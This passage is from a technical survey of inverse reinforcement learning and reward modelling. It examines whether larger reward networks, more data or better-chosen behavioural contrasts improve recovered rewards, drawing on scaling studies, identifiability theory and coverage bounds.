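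This is a fairly clear case of a small network limiting recovery, because the features determine the reward exactly and the data are plentiful. Two million steps over 10,000 states average about 200 per state, though only two or three for each of the 81 possible actions. Li and Burdick didn't vary the number of trajectories, so nobody knows whether the curve would have flattened sooner with fewer trajectories.

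Their network also had to represent more than the reward. It outputs f(s) = r(s) + γV*(s), where V*(s) is the most reward the agent can expect to collect from state s onwards. They then recover the reward by subtracting γ times the best expected value of f at the next state. This avoids solving a planning problem at every training step. However, V* depends on every object the agent might reach or avoid, so it can be much more complicated than r. Larger networks may therefore have helped partly because they represented V* better, in which case a network that outputs only the reward could be smaller.

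### 360 million parameters for road preferences

Barnes and colleagues (2023) ran the largest published test outside language models in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*. They learned the preferences of drivers and two-wheeler riders from 110 million Google Maps training routes, on a road graph with 200 million states. They compared a linear reward, a small neural network with two hidden layers of 18 units, a reward with a separate parameter for every edge of the graph, and the sum of the last two.

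The table gives their maximum-entropy results for driving in nine metropolitan areas, so its first two rows compare Ziebart's linear reward with Wulfmeier's deep one. An exact match means the highest-reward route is the one the driver took. Negative log-likelihood measures how unlikely the drivers' routes are under the model, so lower is better.

| Reward | Parameters in the worldwide version | Exact matches | Negative log-likelihood |
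|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 3,900 | 45.2% | 4.44 |
| Neural network | 144,000 | 45.4% | 3.73 |
| One parameter per edge | 360 million | 49.2% | 26.75 |
| Network plus one per edge | about 360 million | 50.1% | 2.89 |

Replacing the linear reward with a network improved the likelihood but barely changed the number of exact matches. With a new planning algorithm that Barnes and colleagues developed, the network's advantage was 0.7 percentage points. Adding parameters for individual edges helped far more. These parameters let the reward store facts about particular roads that the features leave out, whereas hidden units make it a more expressive function of the features. In Nottingham, for example, the map data wrongly marked a road as private because it had a gate, although the gate is never closed, and the model learned a large positive reward that cancelled the error. Edge parameters don't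 help with roads that are missing from the training data.

In the third row, the model with only a parameter per edge produced more exact matches than the network but a far worse likelihood. Whether the per-edge parameters appear to have helped therefore depends on the measure.

Barnes and colleagues report gains of 15.9% for driving and 24.1% for two-wheelers, relative to a baseline that picks the fastest route with hand-tuned penalties. For driving worldwide, exact matches rose from 42.8% to 49.6%. These gains combine a new algorithm with a larger reward model, so size alone doesn't explain them. They also measure only route prediction. As with the Pittsburgh taxi drivers, nobody knows the true reward, and Barnes and colleagues acknowledge that their model will learn some rewards that don't reflect what travellers want. They did not try a larger network on the same road features, which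 would have been the closest counterpart to the test in IR³.

### What theory guarantees for very wide networks

Theorists have studied what happens when the reward network is much wider than the task seems to need. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Overparameterization*, analyse a reward with one hidden layer of m units:

r(x) = (1/m) Σ b_j max(0, θ_j · x)

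Here x is the feature vector of a state and action. Training changes the weights θ_j but keeps the random signs b_j fixed. It aims to maximise the likelihood of the expert's actions, assuming the expert follows the best policy for r plus a bonus for randomness. The algorithm alternates between a single step that updates the estimated values of actions and a slower step that updates the reward. The reward update raises the reward along the expert's trajectories and lowers it along those of the current policy.

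They prove that the gradient of the likelihood shrinks towards zero as training continues, apart from an error that depends on the network's width, m. The slowest-shrinking part of that error falls as m^(−1/4), so halving it takes a network 16 times as wide. They also show that, for a fixed policy, the training objective becomes concave as m grows, with a departure from concavity of order m^(−1/2). Gradient ascent can't get stuck at a lower peak of a concave objective, so in the limit of infinite width the algorithm finds the highest available likelihood.

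A wide network may also do better than a narrow one because it is easier to train, even if the narrow one could have represented the same reward. So a rise in fidelity with size doesn't prove that the smaller networks were unable to represent the reward.

Zhang and colleagues go further and say that their algorithm recovers the ground-truth reward. Their final result bounds something else:

L(true reward) − L(recovered reward) ≤ ε

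L is the expected log-likelihood of the expert's behaviour. Two rewards that lead to the same policy have the same likelihood, so this gap in L can be zero while the rewards differ, for example by potential shaping. Zhang and colleagues argue that the optimum is unique, citing the approximate concavity and an assumption about the value estimates, but a concave function can have many maximisers, all of which explain the expert equally well. The theorem therefore guarantees only how well the learned reward explains the expert's behaviour.

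Their formula requires at least 2 log(2/δ) / (ε²m²(1 − γ)²) expert trajectories for the bound to hold with probability 1 − δ. With ε = 0.1, γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.05, a network with m = 300 units would need less than one trajectory. This happens because the proof assumes that the range of the log-likelihood shrinks in proportion to 1/m, which makes a fixed ε easier to achieve with a wider network. The formula therefore does not show that width can replace demonstrations.

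Zhang and colleagues trained simulated robots on four movement tasks, using one expert trajectory per task. The reward network always had two hidden layers of 64 units. The resulting policies did well, with a return of 5,075 on the Half-Cheetah task compared with the expert's 5,098, and 4,920 on Ant compared with 5,926. The researchers didn't compare the recovered rewards with the true ones, so the experiments add nothing to what the theorem establishes about reward recovery.

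### Preferences are a different kind of evidence

Most of what researchers know about the size of reward networks comes from models trained on preference labels. A judge sees two responses to a prompt and picks the better one. Under the standard Bradley–Terry model, the judge picks A over B with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))), where r is the reward. Adding the same prompt-dependent constant to both rewards doesn't change this probability. The same is true in contrastive inverse reinforcement learning, which has almost the same training loss.

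The evidence is different, though, because an expert's response is a sample from a policy that has moved towards higher reward, and nobody has judged it better than the response it is paired with. Consider the earlier prompt with responses A and B, whose true rewards are 2 and 4. If we draw one response from each model, the two are identical 56% of the time, and we learn nothing about which is better. In the other pairs, the expert's response is better only 73% of the time, whereas a Bradley–Terry judge comparing A with B directly would choose B 88% of the time.

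An experimenter can also show a judge any two responses, including some that neither model would ever write, whereas demonstrations cover only what the policies do. A judge's label does not depend on β or on how close training came to the optimum.

Preference labels have weaknesses too, since judges disagree and may reward length or formatting. If a judge is perfectly consistent, the labels show only which of two responses is better, not by how much, whereas the frequencies in an expert's behaviour do carry information about the size of the gap. A study of preference labels can therefore show that larger reward networks learn more from good comparisons, but not that a particular set of demonstrations contains more to learn.

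### How preference models improve with size and data

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the human judge with a fixed "gold-standard" reward model. They trained proxy reward models on its labels, optimised against each proxy, and tracked the gold model's score during optimisation. This score rose at first, then fell as the optimisation exploited the proxy's errors. To isolate the effect of proxy size, they fixed the policy size at 1.2 billion parameters and the training data at 90,000 comparisons.

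The experiments used both reinforcement learning and best-of-N selection, which generates N responses and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. For best-of-N, both coefficients of the fitted curve changed smoothly with proxy size. For reinforcement learning, one coefficient could stay constant across sizes while the other changed smoothly. The fits were regular enough to predict the peak gold score for proxies of different sizes. Peak gold score is a better test of whether a proxy is too small than accuracy on a fixed set of pairs, because errors that a policy would find and exploit lower the score.

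A recent successor, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), focuses on data. It uses a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. The number of comparisons M rises from 600 to 300,000, with 300 comparisons per prompt, so the number of prompts rises from 2 to 1,000. A law based on √(log M) fits well at all three proxy sizes, with and without label noise.

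That function never levels off, but it grows slowly. It rises by 40% over the whole 500-fold range of M, and by only 3% between 50,000 and 100,000. If an experiment only doubled its data in that region, the slow growth could easily look like a plateau. The law describes reward gained through optimisation on preference labels, so it doesn't predict how the correlation in IR³ should grow, but it is a reason for tests that vary the data by more than a factor of two.

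Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, varied both size and data on human judgements. They took about 15 million pairs of answers from the question-and-answer site StackExchange, treated the answer with more net votes as preferred, and trained models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. The results depended on the type of test:

- On adversarial tests, in which the worse response contains a planted error or is well written but off topic, the loss fell as a power law in the amount of data at every model size.
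- On objective tests, such as mathematics and coding, the 1.5-billion model failed to generalise at all. The 7-billion model improved slightly on two tests and got worse with more data on harder ones. The 72-billion model improved on all of them.
- On subjective tests, which use the preferences of people or of GPT-4, more data didn't reduce the loss at any size, and the 7- and 72-billion models performed about equally well.

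Someone with only the 7-billion-parameter model would conclude from the objective tests that more data was useless or harmful for hard questions, even though the same data helped a larger model. The combination that IR³ did not test could have revealed this kind of interaction between model size and data.

Part of the apparent plateau with model size on the subjective tests came from how performance was measured. Wang and colleagues found that larger models rely less on length and formatting, while many of the judges in these tests favour long, heavily formatted answers. After they adjusted for style, the 72-billion-parameter model beat the 7-billion one on most of the subjective tests. More data still didn't help, and they suspect that StackExchange voters and the judges also disagree in other ways.

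Their models were slow to learn the exceptions to voters' preference for longer answers. Early in training, accuracy was already 82% on pairs where voters preferred the longer answer, but only 57% where they preferred the shorter one. Accuracy on the longer-answer pairs then stayed roughly constant, while accuracy on the shorter-answer pairs grew with the logarithm of the data. An average over both groups would hide most of that progress if voters preferred the longer answer in most test pairs. The largest model's training loss also dropped suddenly after about 12.6 million pairs, which a shorter run would not have shown.

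### A scaling law for telling policies apart

*Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is the closest of these studies to contrastive inverse reinforcement learning. It starts from the same log-ratio identity and uses behaviour to train a reward model, POLAR, to recognise when two responses come from the same policy. Given a prompt, a reference response and a candidate, POLAR is trained to score a candidate from the reference's policy above one from a different policy. The policies come from a large and varied pool of language models, and the study uses human rankings only in a later fine-tuning stage.

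Dou and colleagues trained five models of 50 million to 1 billion parameters on up to 54 billion tokens, and fitted the validation loss L with power laws in the number of parameters N and the training compute C:

L = 0.9 × N^(−0.0425)

L = 2.4 × C^(−0.0342)

Both fits are close, with R² of about 0.99. If N counts individual parameters, the loss under the first law falls from about 0.42 to 0.37 across the range, while random guessing would give a loss of 0.69. Doubling the model cuts the loss by only 3%, but the improvement continues to 1 billion parameters, with no sign of stopping near 100 million. The comparison with IR³ is loose because these counts cover whole language models, whereas IR³'s 98-million-parameter network sits on top of a backbone with billions. The fitted formula also has no term for a minimum loss, so it can't show whether the loss would eventually level off.

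Dou and colleagues trained versions of their reward model with 1.8 and 7 billion parameters for practical use. The two predicted human preferences about equally well, but when they were used as rewards for training Llama-3.1-8B, the average score over 20 benchmarks was 52.7 with the smaller model and 56.3 with the larger one. For a 32-billion-parameter policy, the scores were 68.6 and 70.5. For two other policies, the scores differed by about half a point. So a larger reward model can be a better training signal even when it is about as accurate on fixed comparisons as a smaller one.

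This is a serious objection to judging network size by correlation alone, but it is weaker against IR³, where Beigi and colleagues also retrained policies and saw almost no benefit from enlarging the network to 210 million parameters. In POLAR, too, the kind of data mattered at least as much as size. A third policy, InternLM3-8B, averaged 62.6 with the 1.8-billion-parameter reward model trained to tell policies apart, and 60.8 with a 7-billion-parameter model trained only on the human rankings.

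## What can the data determine, however large the network?

If two rewards lead to the same behaviour, nobody can tell from that behaviour which is the true one, whatever network they use. To find out how many rewards share a behaviour, theorists start by assuming that the observer knows the expert's policy exactly.

### Ten numbers that behaviour leaves open

Suppose a noisy expert makes a sequence of decisions to maximise its discounted reward plus a bonus for acting randomly, where β sets the size of the bonus. This bonus is equivalent to the earlier penalty on drift, with a baseline that chooses every action equally often. The value function V(s) is the most the expert can expect to collect from state s onwards, including the bonus. Cao and colleagues derive a formula that gives every reward consistent with the expert's policy.

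1. Choosing action a in state s is worth R(s, a) + γE[V(s′)], where s′ is the next state.
2. The best policy again has an exponential form, so β log π(a|s) equals the worth of the action minus V(s).
3. Rearranging gives R(s, a) = β log π(a|s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)].

The observer knows everything on the right-hand side except V, and the policy gives no information about V. We can choose any number v(s) for each state and compute R from the formula. For that reward, v satisfies the equation that defines the best achievable values, because the expert's action probabilities sum to one in every state. v is the only solution, because if another exceeded v by at most m, applying the equation repeatedly would shrink that bound to γm, then γ²m, and so on towards zero. The same argument bounds how far another solution could fall below v. So the expert's policy is optimal for every reward built this way.

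With 10 states and 4 actions, the reward consists of 40 numbers. The policy has 4 probabilities in each state, but they sum to one, so it supplies 3 free numbers per state, or 30 in all. That leaves 10 numbers undetermined, one v(s) for each state. Changing them is potential shaping, with Φ = −v.

This ambiguity can lead to wrong predictions when the discount factor changes, as the driver from the first example shows. Her true rewards are 0 then 10 for the motorway, and 4 then 4 for the lane. With γ = 0.9, shaping can move the arrival rewards to the first step, giving 9 then 0 for the motorway and 7.6 then 0 for the lane, without changing the totals or her behaviour. With γ = 0.3, the lane is worth more under the true rewards (5.2 to 3), but the motorway is still worth more under the shaped ones (9 to 7.6), so an observer who had recovered the shaped rewards would wrongly predict that she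 takes the motorway.

Setting every v(s) to zero gives the simplest reward in the set, R(s, a) = β log π(a|s). A classifier trained to predict the expert's actions already provides this reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) proves that this reward gives the correct difference in value between any two policies, as long as the dynamics and the discount don't change. The ten open numbers matter only for changing the environment or interpreting the individual rewards.

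The count also relies on the expert being noisy. *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?* (Zhao, Wang and Bai, 2024) describes the feasible reward set for an expert that is exactly optimal. Besides the free v(s), each action that the expert never takes has its own free number, zero or greater, for how much worse it is than the best action. An expert that takes only one action in each of the 10 states therefore leaves 10 + 30 = 40 numbers open at each step, as many as the reward has, and its behaviour constrains the reward only through inequalities.

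### A second environment

A second environment helps because it gives another formula for the same reward. Suppose the observer knows the policies of two experts that share a reward but face different dynamics or discounts. Then for every state and action,

β log π₁(a|s) + v₁(s) − γ₁E₁[v₁(s′)] = β log π₂(a|s) + v₂(s) − γ₂E₂[v₂(s′)]

With 10 states and 4 actions, this gives 40 linear equations in 20 unknowns, which are the 10 state values for each expert. One degree of freedom always remains, because adding a constant to the reward changes neither policy. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) proves that the two experts determine the reward up to a constant if and only if a particular matrix has rank 2|S| − 1, where |S| is the number of states. The matrix has one block of rows for each action, with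 I − γ₁P₁ beside I − γ₂P₂, where P₁ and P₂ hold the transition probabilities for that action. For 10 states, the required rank is 19.

The condition often holds. Rolland and colleagues generated 100 random problems with 18 states and 5 actions, and the rank was the required 35 in all of them. In a grid of 100 cells, changing the chance of a random slip from 0.4 to 0.2 was enough to satisfy the condition, and so was changing only the discount.

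The data cannot determine the reward when part of the state, such as the weather, changes independently of the agent's actions. The reward could then contain any function of the weather, because no action affects how much of that reward the agent collects. Rolland and colleagues prove that adding more experts never resolves this. In their example, a firm chooses how much to invest while its productivity varies randomly. With 400 states, the required rank is 799, but two environments gave a rank of 552.

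Assuming a form for the reward helped where adding environments could not. When Rolland and colleagues assumed that the firm's reward was a weighted sum of sales, existing capital and new investment, the two experts' behaviour determined all three weights exactly. If the assumed form is wrong, however, the recovered reward may be wrong too, as with the linear reward for correct answers with sources. A larger reward network allows more candidate rewards, so the same behaviour narrows them down less.

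The data may also not need to determine the whole reward. Rolland and colleagues show that any reward that fits two experts will produce the best policy in a third environment if watching an expert there would not rule out any more rewards. In a grid with random wind, watching four experts, each under a different wind, narrowed the candidate rewards as far as possible. The recovered reward still differed visibly from the true one, but a policy trained on it under a new wind matched the best policy.

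### A rank condition that holds by a hair

The rank condition is either met or not, but real data only approximate the two policies. In *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) construct a case in which the condition is met but the recovered reward is still useless in other environments.

Both environments have two states and two actions, with γ = 0.9 and β = 1. The true reward is 1 per step in state 1 and 0 per step in state 0. In the first environment, the next state is 0 with probability 0.75 whatever the agent does, so the agent picks both actions equally often. In the second, the next state is 0 with probability 0.25, except that taking action 0 in state 0 raises this probability by a small amount b. The rank condition holds for any b above zero.

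Suppose the observer recovers the exact negative of the true reward. This inverted reward explains the first expert perfectly. If b is 0.01, the second expert avoids the harmful action about 50.2% of the time, while the inverted reward predicts 49.8%. The observer would need about 50,000 visits to state 0 for this gap to reach twice the standard error, the typical size of a sampling error.

The mistake leads to a large loss in a third environment, where the agent can never leave state 1 and can leave state 0 only by taking action 1. (The paper's formula for this environment has state 1 in place of state 0, apparently a misprint, since the reported loss matches the version described here.) An agent with the true reward leaves state 0 with probability 0.79 at each step, compared with 0.04 for an agent trained on the inverted reward. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour report a loss of 4.81, out of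 a best possible total of about 16.2.

Their remedy is to measure how different the two environments are. Each possible reward is a point in a space with one coordinate for each state-action pair. The rewards that fit one expert form a flat surface through the true reward, and those that fit the other expert form another. If the rank condition holds, the surfaces meet only at the true reward and at rewards that differ from it by a constant. With finite data, each surface thickens into a slab, and the observer knows only that the reward lies where the slabs overlap. The closer the slabs are to parallel, the longer their overlap and the less precisely the data determine the reward.

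Principal angles measure how steeply the surfaces cross. The first is the smallest angle between a direction in one surface and a direction in the other. The second is the smallest such angle among directions perpendicular to that first pair. The first angle is always zero here, because both surfaces contain the constant shifts. Call the second angle θ. If the recovered reward lies within a distance e of both surfaces, it lies within e / sin(θ/2) of the true reward, apart from a constant. The factor 1 / sin(θ/2) is 2 when θ is 60 degrees and about 57 when θ is 2 degrees. The bound on the loss in a new environment contains the square of this factor, which is 4 in the first case and about 3,300 in the second.

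The bound explains why similar environments are a poor source of evidence, but it isn't precise enough for planning an experiment. Another of its factors is |A|^(2+h) exp(2rh/β), where |A| is the number of actions, h = 1/(1 − γ) and r is the largest reward. For two actions, γ = 0.9 and r = β, this factor is about 2 × 10¹². Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour acknowledge that the constants are large and worst-case.

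Their experiments do support the claim that the angle matters. They learned a reward from two experts in a windy grid, one acting under wind from the north and the other under wind from the east, using between 1,000 and a million demonstrations. Stronger wind made the two environments less alike and increased the angle. With a larger angle, the recovered reward was closer to the true one and worked better in two new environments.

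The rank test becomes unreliable when the observer has to estimate the dynamics, because small errors can raise the rank of a matrix. Rolland and colleagues therefore require the matrix's second-smallest singular value, which measures how far the matrix is from losing a further rank, to exceed ε√(2|A|) times the larger discount, where ε bounds the estimation error in each transition matrix. For four actions and a larger discount of 0.9, the singular value has to exceed about 2.5ε.

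### Prompts, responses and tokens

If a language model's whole response counts as one action, answering a single prompt is one decision. No state follows it, so γ = 0 and the formula reduces to a log probability plus a constant for each prompt. If the baseline policy is not uniform, the log ratio of the model's probability to the baseline's replaces the log probability, which gives the identity derived earlier. For a prompt with 1,000 possible responses, the reward has 1,000 values, and the policy determines 999 independent ones. Only the prompt's constant remains undetermined, provided that both models can produce every response.

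A second environment can't remove the prompt offset. With both discounts at zero, the two halves of the stacked matrix are identical, so for 10 prompts its rank is 10 instead of the required 19. Users choose the prompts, and nothing the model writes affects which prompt it gets, so an observer can't learn from its responses whether a good answer about cooking earns more than a good answer about tax. An observer who needs the offsets must use other information, such as a rule that a refusal always earns zero, or ratings that compare answers to different prompts.

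The ambiguity is greater when each token has its own reward. With a vocabulary of four tokens, responses of exactly two tokens and no discounting, the prompt and the four possible first tokens give five states, so there are 20 token rewards. The policy provides only 15 independent numbers, which leaves 5 unknowns, one for each state. Along any response, all of these cancel except the prompt's. The observer can therefore recover the total reward of each of the 16 responses up to a single shared offset, but can't determine how each total is divided between the two tokens. The reward network in IR³ avoids this problem by scoring whole responses.

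Many systems break the condition that both models can produce every response. A language model gives every token some probability, but these systems sample only from the most likely tokens. Suppose both models keep the same 50 tokens out of 50,000 at each step. Then only one in a billion of the possible three-token continuations can appear, and the observer gets no evidence about the reward of the others. If 400 of the 1,000 responses in the earlier count never appear, behaviour determines only the 599 differences among the remaining 600 and leaves 401 numbers undetermined. If the baseline produces a response and the expert never does, the observer learns that training made the response less likely, but not by how much.

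Even without truncation, a response with a probability of one in a billion will almost certainly be missing from 50,000 pairs. It is still identified under the theorem, but in practice its score depends on the features it shares with other responses.

How much the numbers the data leave undetermined matter depends on what the observer wants to do. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) quantifies this by finding the answer with the smallest worst-case error over all rewards in the feasible set. The paper calls that error the uninformativeness of the data for the task. Suppose all rewards lie between 0 and 1, and behaviour shows that one response to a prompt is better than another by 0.4.

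- To compare these two responses, the observer needs only the gap, so the uninformativeness is zero.
- The reward of the worse response could be anywhere from 0 to 0.6. If a second prompt has the same gap, the difference between the two worse responses lies between −0.6 and 0.6. The safest guess is 0, with a possible error of 0.6.
- A response that neither model ever produces could have any reward from 0 to 1, so its advantage over the worse response lies between −0.6 and 1. The safest guess is 0.2, with a possible error of 0.8.

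Most existing methods choose one reward from the feasible set and use it as if it were true. Lazzati and Metelli object that this gives no warning when the possible error is large. A larger network doesn't change the feasible set, though it may change which reward the method chooses.

### Fifty comparisons out of 50,000

With finite data, a difference between two features can be identifiable in theory and still almost unknown in practice. Suppose the reward of a response is w₁ × correctness + w₂ × length, and the true weights are 1 and 0. A judge compares pairs of responses and, under the logistic Bradley–Terry model from earlier, prefers the first with probability

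p = 1 / (1 + exp(−w · d))

where d is the difference between the two responses in correctness and length. Of 50,000 comparisons, 49,950 have d = (1, 1), so the first response is both correct and longer. The other 50 have d = (−1, 1), so the first response is longer and the second is correct.

For a logistic model, the information in one comparison is p(1 − p) times the square of the difference along the direction of interest. The directions here are perpendicular, so each can be handled separately, and its standard error is one over the square root of its total information.

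1. For the common pairs, w · d = 1, so p = 0.731. For the rare pairs, w · d = −1, so p = 0.269. In both cases p(1 − p) = 0.1966.
2. Both differences have a squared length of 1² + 1² = 2, so each comparison contributes 2 × 0.1966 = 0.393 along its own direction and nothing along the other.
3. The standard error along the common direction is 1/√(0.393 × 49,950), or 0.007.
4. The standard error along the rare direction is 1/√(0.393 × 50), or 0.23.

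| Comparisons | Common pairs | Rare pairs | Error, common direction | Error, rare direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original set | 49,950 | 50 | 0.007 | 0.23 |
| Whole set doubled | 99,900 | 100 | 0.005 | 0.16 |
| Original set plus 500 rare pairs | 49,950 | 550 | 0.007 | 0.07 |

The 500 chosen comparisons help more than the 50,000 ordinary ones. To get the same precision from the same mixture, the observer would need 550,000 comparisons in total, because only one in a thousand is of the rare kind.

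In the original set, the sum of the two weights has a standard error of 0.01, but each weight has a standard error of 0.16. The observer could easily estimate weights of 0.8 and 0.2 and wrongly conclude that the reward favours length. If the 50 rare comparisons were missing, any two weights that add up to 1 would fit equally well, including a reward for length alone. With those comparisons, the observer can rule out a reward for length alone but still can't tell a small preference for length from none.

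A test set with the same mixture of pairs as the training data barely reveals the problem. On such a test set, a reward for length alone predicts preferences only 0.05 percentage points less accurately than the true reward, because the two rewards order all pairs the same way except the rare ones where length and correctness conflict. On those rare pairs, the length reward's accuracy is 27%, compared with 73% for the true reward.

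This calculation also applies to contrastive inverse reinforcement learning with one baseline response per prompt, because the loss is almost the same. It can therefore be used to test whether sampling error caused the plateau in IR³, where the correlation stopped at 0.89. If it had, doubling the pairs would have halved the variance of that error in every direction the pairs cover, and the correlation would have risen to about 0.94. Beigi and colleagues still found 0.89. So either the missing part of the reward lies in directions that their pairs hardly cover, or something other than sampling error caused the plateau.

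Very large reward gaps make the size of a weight harder to estimate, because the choices become almost perfectly consistent. With a gap of 1 between two responses, p(1 − p) is 0.197. With a gap of 5, it is 0.0066, so the observer needs about 30 times as many comparisons to estimate the gap with the same absolute precision.

### Coverage constants in error bounds

Theoretical bounds express the same problem through a coverage constant, which compares the data with the situations in which someone will judge the reward. Zhao and colleagues use the following version for tasks with H steps and S states:

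C* = (1/HS) × Σ (evaluation policy's visits) / (data's visits)

The sum runs over every combination of step, state and action, and "visits" means the probability of reaching that combination. The constant is large if the evaluation policy often visits a combination that is rare in the data, and infinite if the data omit that combination.

In the logistic example, the two kinds of comparison can be treated as two actions in a single state. The original data contain 0.1% rare pairs, so if the evaluation uses both kinds equally often, the constant C* is 0.5/0.999 + 0.5/0.001, or about 500. Doubling the data leaves C* at about 500, but adding 500 rare pairs raises their share to 1.1% and lowers C* to about 46. The variance along the rare direction fell by the same factor of eleven.

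Zhao and colleagues prove that, apart from logarithmic factors, their algorithm needs at most about this many recorded episodes for an error of ε:

H⁴ S C* log N / ε² + H² S C* / (Δε)

The result rests on several assumptions:

- The expert is exactly optimal, and the recorded episodes are independent.
- C* is finite for the policy used in the evaluation.
- The expert takes each action either never or with a probability of at least Δ. Otherwise the observer might need an enormous sample to find out that it ever takes the action.

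N is the number of value functions the observer wants to allow for, counting nearly identical ones as one, and log N is at most roughly proportional to S. The algorithm estimates the reward that would go with each value function, and the error is the largest resulting mistake in the evaluation policy's values. A reward can therefore meet the bound even if it is far from the truth in places the evaluation policy never visits.

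A larger network would not shrink any term in this bound, because the algorithm keeps a separate number for every state and action and so has no approximation error. Zhao and colleagues also prove that for any C* of at least 1, there are problems in which every algorithm needs at least on the order of H² S C* min(S, A) / ε² episodes, where A is the number of actions. This includes algorithms that use neural networks of any size.

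The numbers don't transfer directly to language models, because much of the data is needed to estimate the dynamics, which are known in text generation. But the logistic example has no unknown dynamics either, and its error still depends on the same ratio. Zhao and colleagues also analyse an observer who can choose which states and actions to try. The number of actions then replaces C* in the main term, because the observer can collect whatever the existing data lack.

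To see what a larger network can improve, we need a bound that includes approximation error. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* provides one for a method called GenPQR. The observer first trains a classifier to estimate log π(a|s). The observer must also choose a normalisation, which removes the ambiguity in the reward by fixing the average reward in every state under a reference policy μ. For example, the observer might choose a μ that always does nothing and set the reward for doing nothing to zero. A series of regressions then estimates the long-run value Q of each action under μ, and the reward follows from Q by subtraction.

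With n recorded transitions, the error is at most of the order of

√(C_μ C) / (1 − γ) × [ε_F + √(d_F/n) + √(d_U/(pn))]

Here d_F and d_U measure the flexibility of the regression model and of the classifier. The coverage constant C_μ is the largest ratio of μ(a|s) to π(a|s), and C multiplies it by two similar ratios for states. The bound requires that:

- The expert follows the noisy model with a known discount, and the normalisation is correct.
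- C_μ and C are finite, so the expert sometimes does whatever μ does and visits the states to which μ leads.
- The expert and the classifier both give every action a probability of at least p, and the classifier comes close to the expert's policy.
- Each regression does nearly as well on new data as the best function its model can represent.

| Part of the bound | Larger regression network | More data of the same kind |
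|---|---|---|
| ε_F, the error of the best Q the network can represent | Falls | No change |
| √(d_F/n), sampling error in the regressions | Rises | Falls |
| √(d_U/(pn)), sampling error in the classifier | No change | Falls |
| C_μ and C, coverage | No change | No change |

A larger classifier would similarly help if the original one couldn't represent the expert's policy, though it would also increase d_U. These are upper bounds, so a larger network doesn't necessarily have a larger sampling error in practice. Making either network larger doesn't change the data's coverage.

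Poor coverage multiplies the other errors in the bound, including the approximation error ε_F. If μ always takes an action that the expert takes one time in a thousand, C_μ is at least 1,000, and the bound multiplies ε_F by at least √1,000, or about 32. A larger network might then improve the recovered reward considerably even though the underlying weakness was poor coverage, so an improvement with size does not prove that the data were adequate.

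How much a rare action matters also depends on the method. An earlier method, DeepPQR, learns its value function only from transitions in which the expert took the reference action, while GenPQR learns from all transitions. In a simulation with 2,500 trajectories, increasing the number of actions from 5 to 40 reduced the examples of the reference action from about 6,400 to 800. DeepPQR's mean squared error rose above 4, while GenPQR's stayed below 0.5. Both methods learned from the same behaviour, so some of the error that seems to come from poor coverage can come from not using the information in related actions.

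Adding data on rewards helped further. In a version of the simulation with 20 actions, a second dataset recorded states and noisy rewards but not the actions taken. It provided information about the average reward in each state, though not about the reward for each action. Behaviour alone doesn't determine that average without further information about the reward. Here, the reference action's reward was known to be zero, so behaviour was already enough in theory to identify the reward. Even so, adding 5,000 trajectories from the second dataset reduced GenPQR's error from 0.44 to 0.21, although adding 100 made no clear difference.

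## Which behavioural contrasts improve the recovered reward?

In the earlier logistic example, 500 chosen comparisons improved the estimate of the poorly measured direction more than 50,000 ordinary ones did, but the observer already knew what the data lacked. A researcher with an expert, a baseline and a stock of prompts has to work out which responses to collect and which pairs to emphasise. Under the formula in that example, a comparison carries little information if the two responses hardly differ, or if the expert's response is such an obvious choice that p, the probability of picking it, is close to 1.

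### Too similar, or too easy to tell apart

Suppose a single number x describes each response, and x is normally distributed with standard deviation 1 and mean m for the expert and −m for the baseline. The log of the density ratio is then 2mx, so recovering the reward means estimating the weight 2m. *Featurized Density Ratio Estimation* (2021) uses this example to show how a classifier can fail. The table gives the number of responses, half from each policy, that a logistic classifier needs for a standard error of 10% of the true weight. The information per response is the average of x²p(1 − p), where p is the classifier's probability that the response came from the expert.

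| m | KL divergence (2m²) | Responses a perfect classifier gets right | Responses needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.005 | 52% | 40,000 |
| 1 | 2 | 84% | 380 |
| 3 | 18 | 99.9% | 14,000 |
| 4 | 32 | 99.997% | 530,000 |

In the first row, the policies almost coincide, so sampling noise hides the difference between them. Halving m again would quadruple the number of responses needed. In the last row, the policies barely overlap. Only the very few responses near x = 0, which either policy could have written, show how steeply the ratio changes. In a sample of 1,000 responses, there is a 97% chance that every expert response has a positive x and every baseline response a negative one. When that happens, a larger weight always fits better, so the fitted weight grows without bound, although the true weight is 8.

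In a controlled experiment, the penalty β sets the distance between the baseline and expert policies. For the earlier prompt with rewards of 2 and 4, the baseline gives the better response 20% of the time. The expert gives it 21.6% of the time when β = 20, which is hard to distinguish from no change, and 99.98% of the time when β = 0.2. With β = 0.2, an observer with 1,000 expert responses would usually see only the better response, and couldn't tell a reward gap of 2 from a gap of 20.

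Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020), in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation*, call the second failure the density-chasm problem. They found that estimates of the ratio became poor once the KL divergence exceeded about 20 nats, the unit used in the table. In one test, they compared two Gaussians with standard deviations of one millionth and 1. Their model had the correct form and a single parameter, which they fitted by grid search, so neither the model's capacity nor the optimiser could explain the error. With 10,000 samples, the estimate was still far from the truth, and the error fell only linearly as the sample size grew exponentially.

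A density chasm could therefore produce both of the flat lines in IR³, because a larger network wouldn't help and doubling the pairs would help too little to notice. Whether Beigi and colleagues had this problem depends on which of their inconsistent KL figures is right. If the baseline and the expert differ by 0.0458 nats per token, the difference reaches 20 nats in a response of about 440 tokens. If they differ by 0.458 nats per response, the policies overlap enough to avoid the problem. A reward network that picks out the expert's response almost every time would be a warning sign of a chasm.

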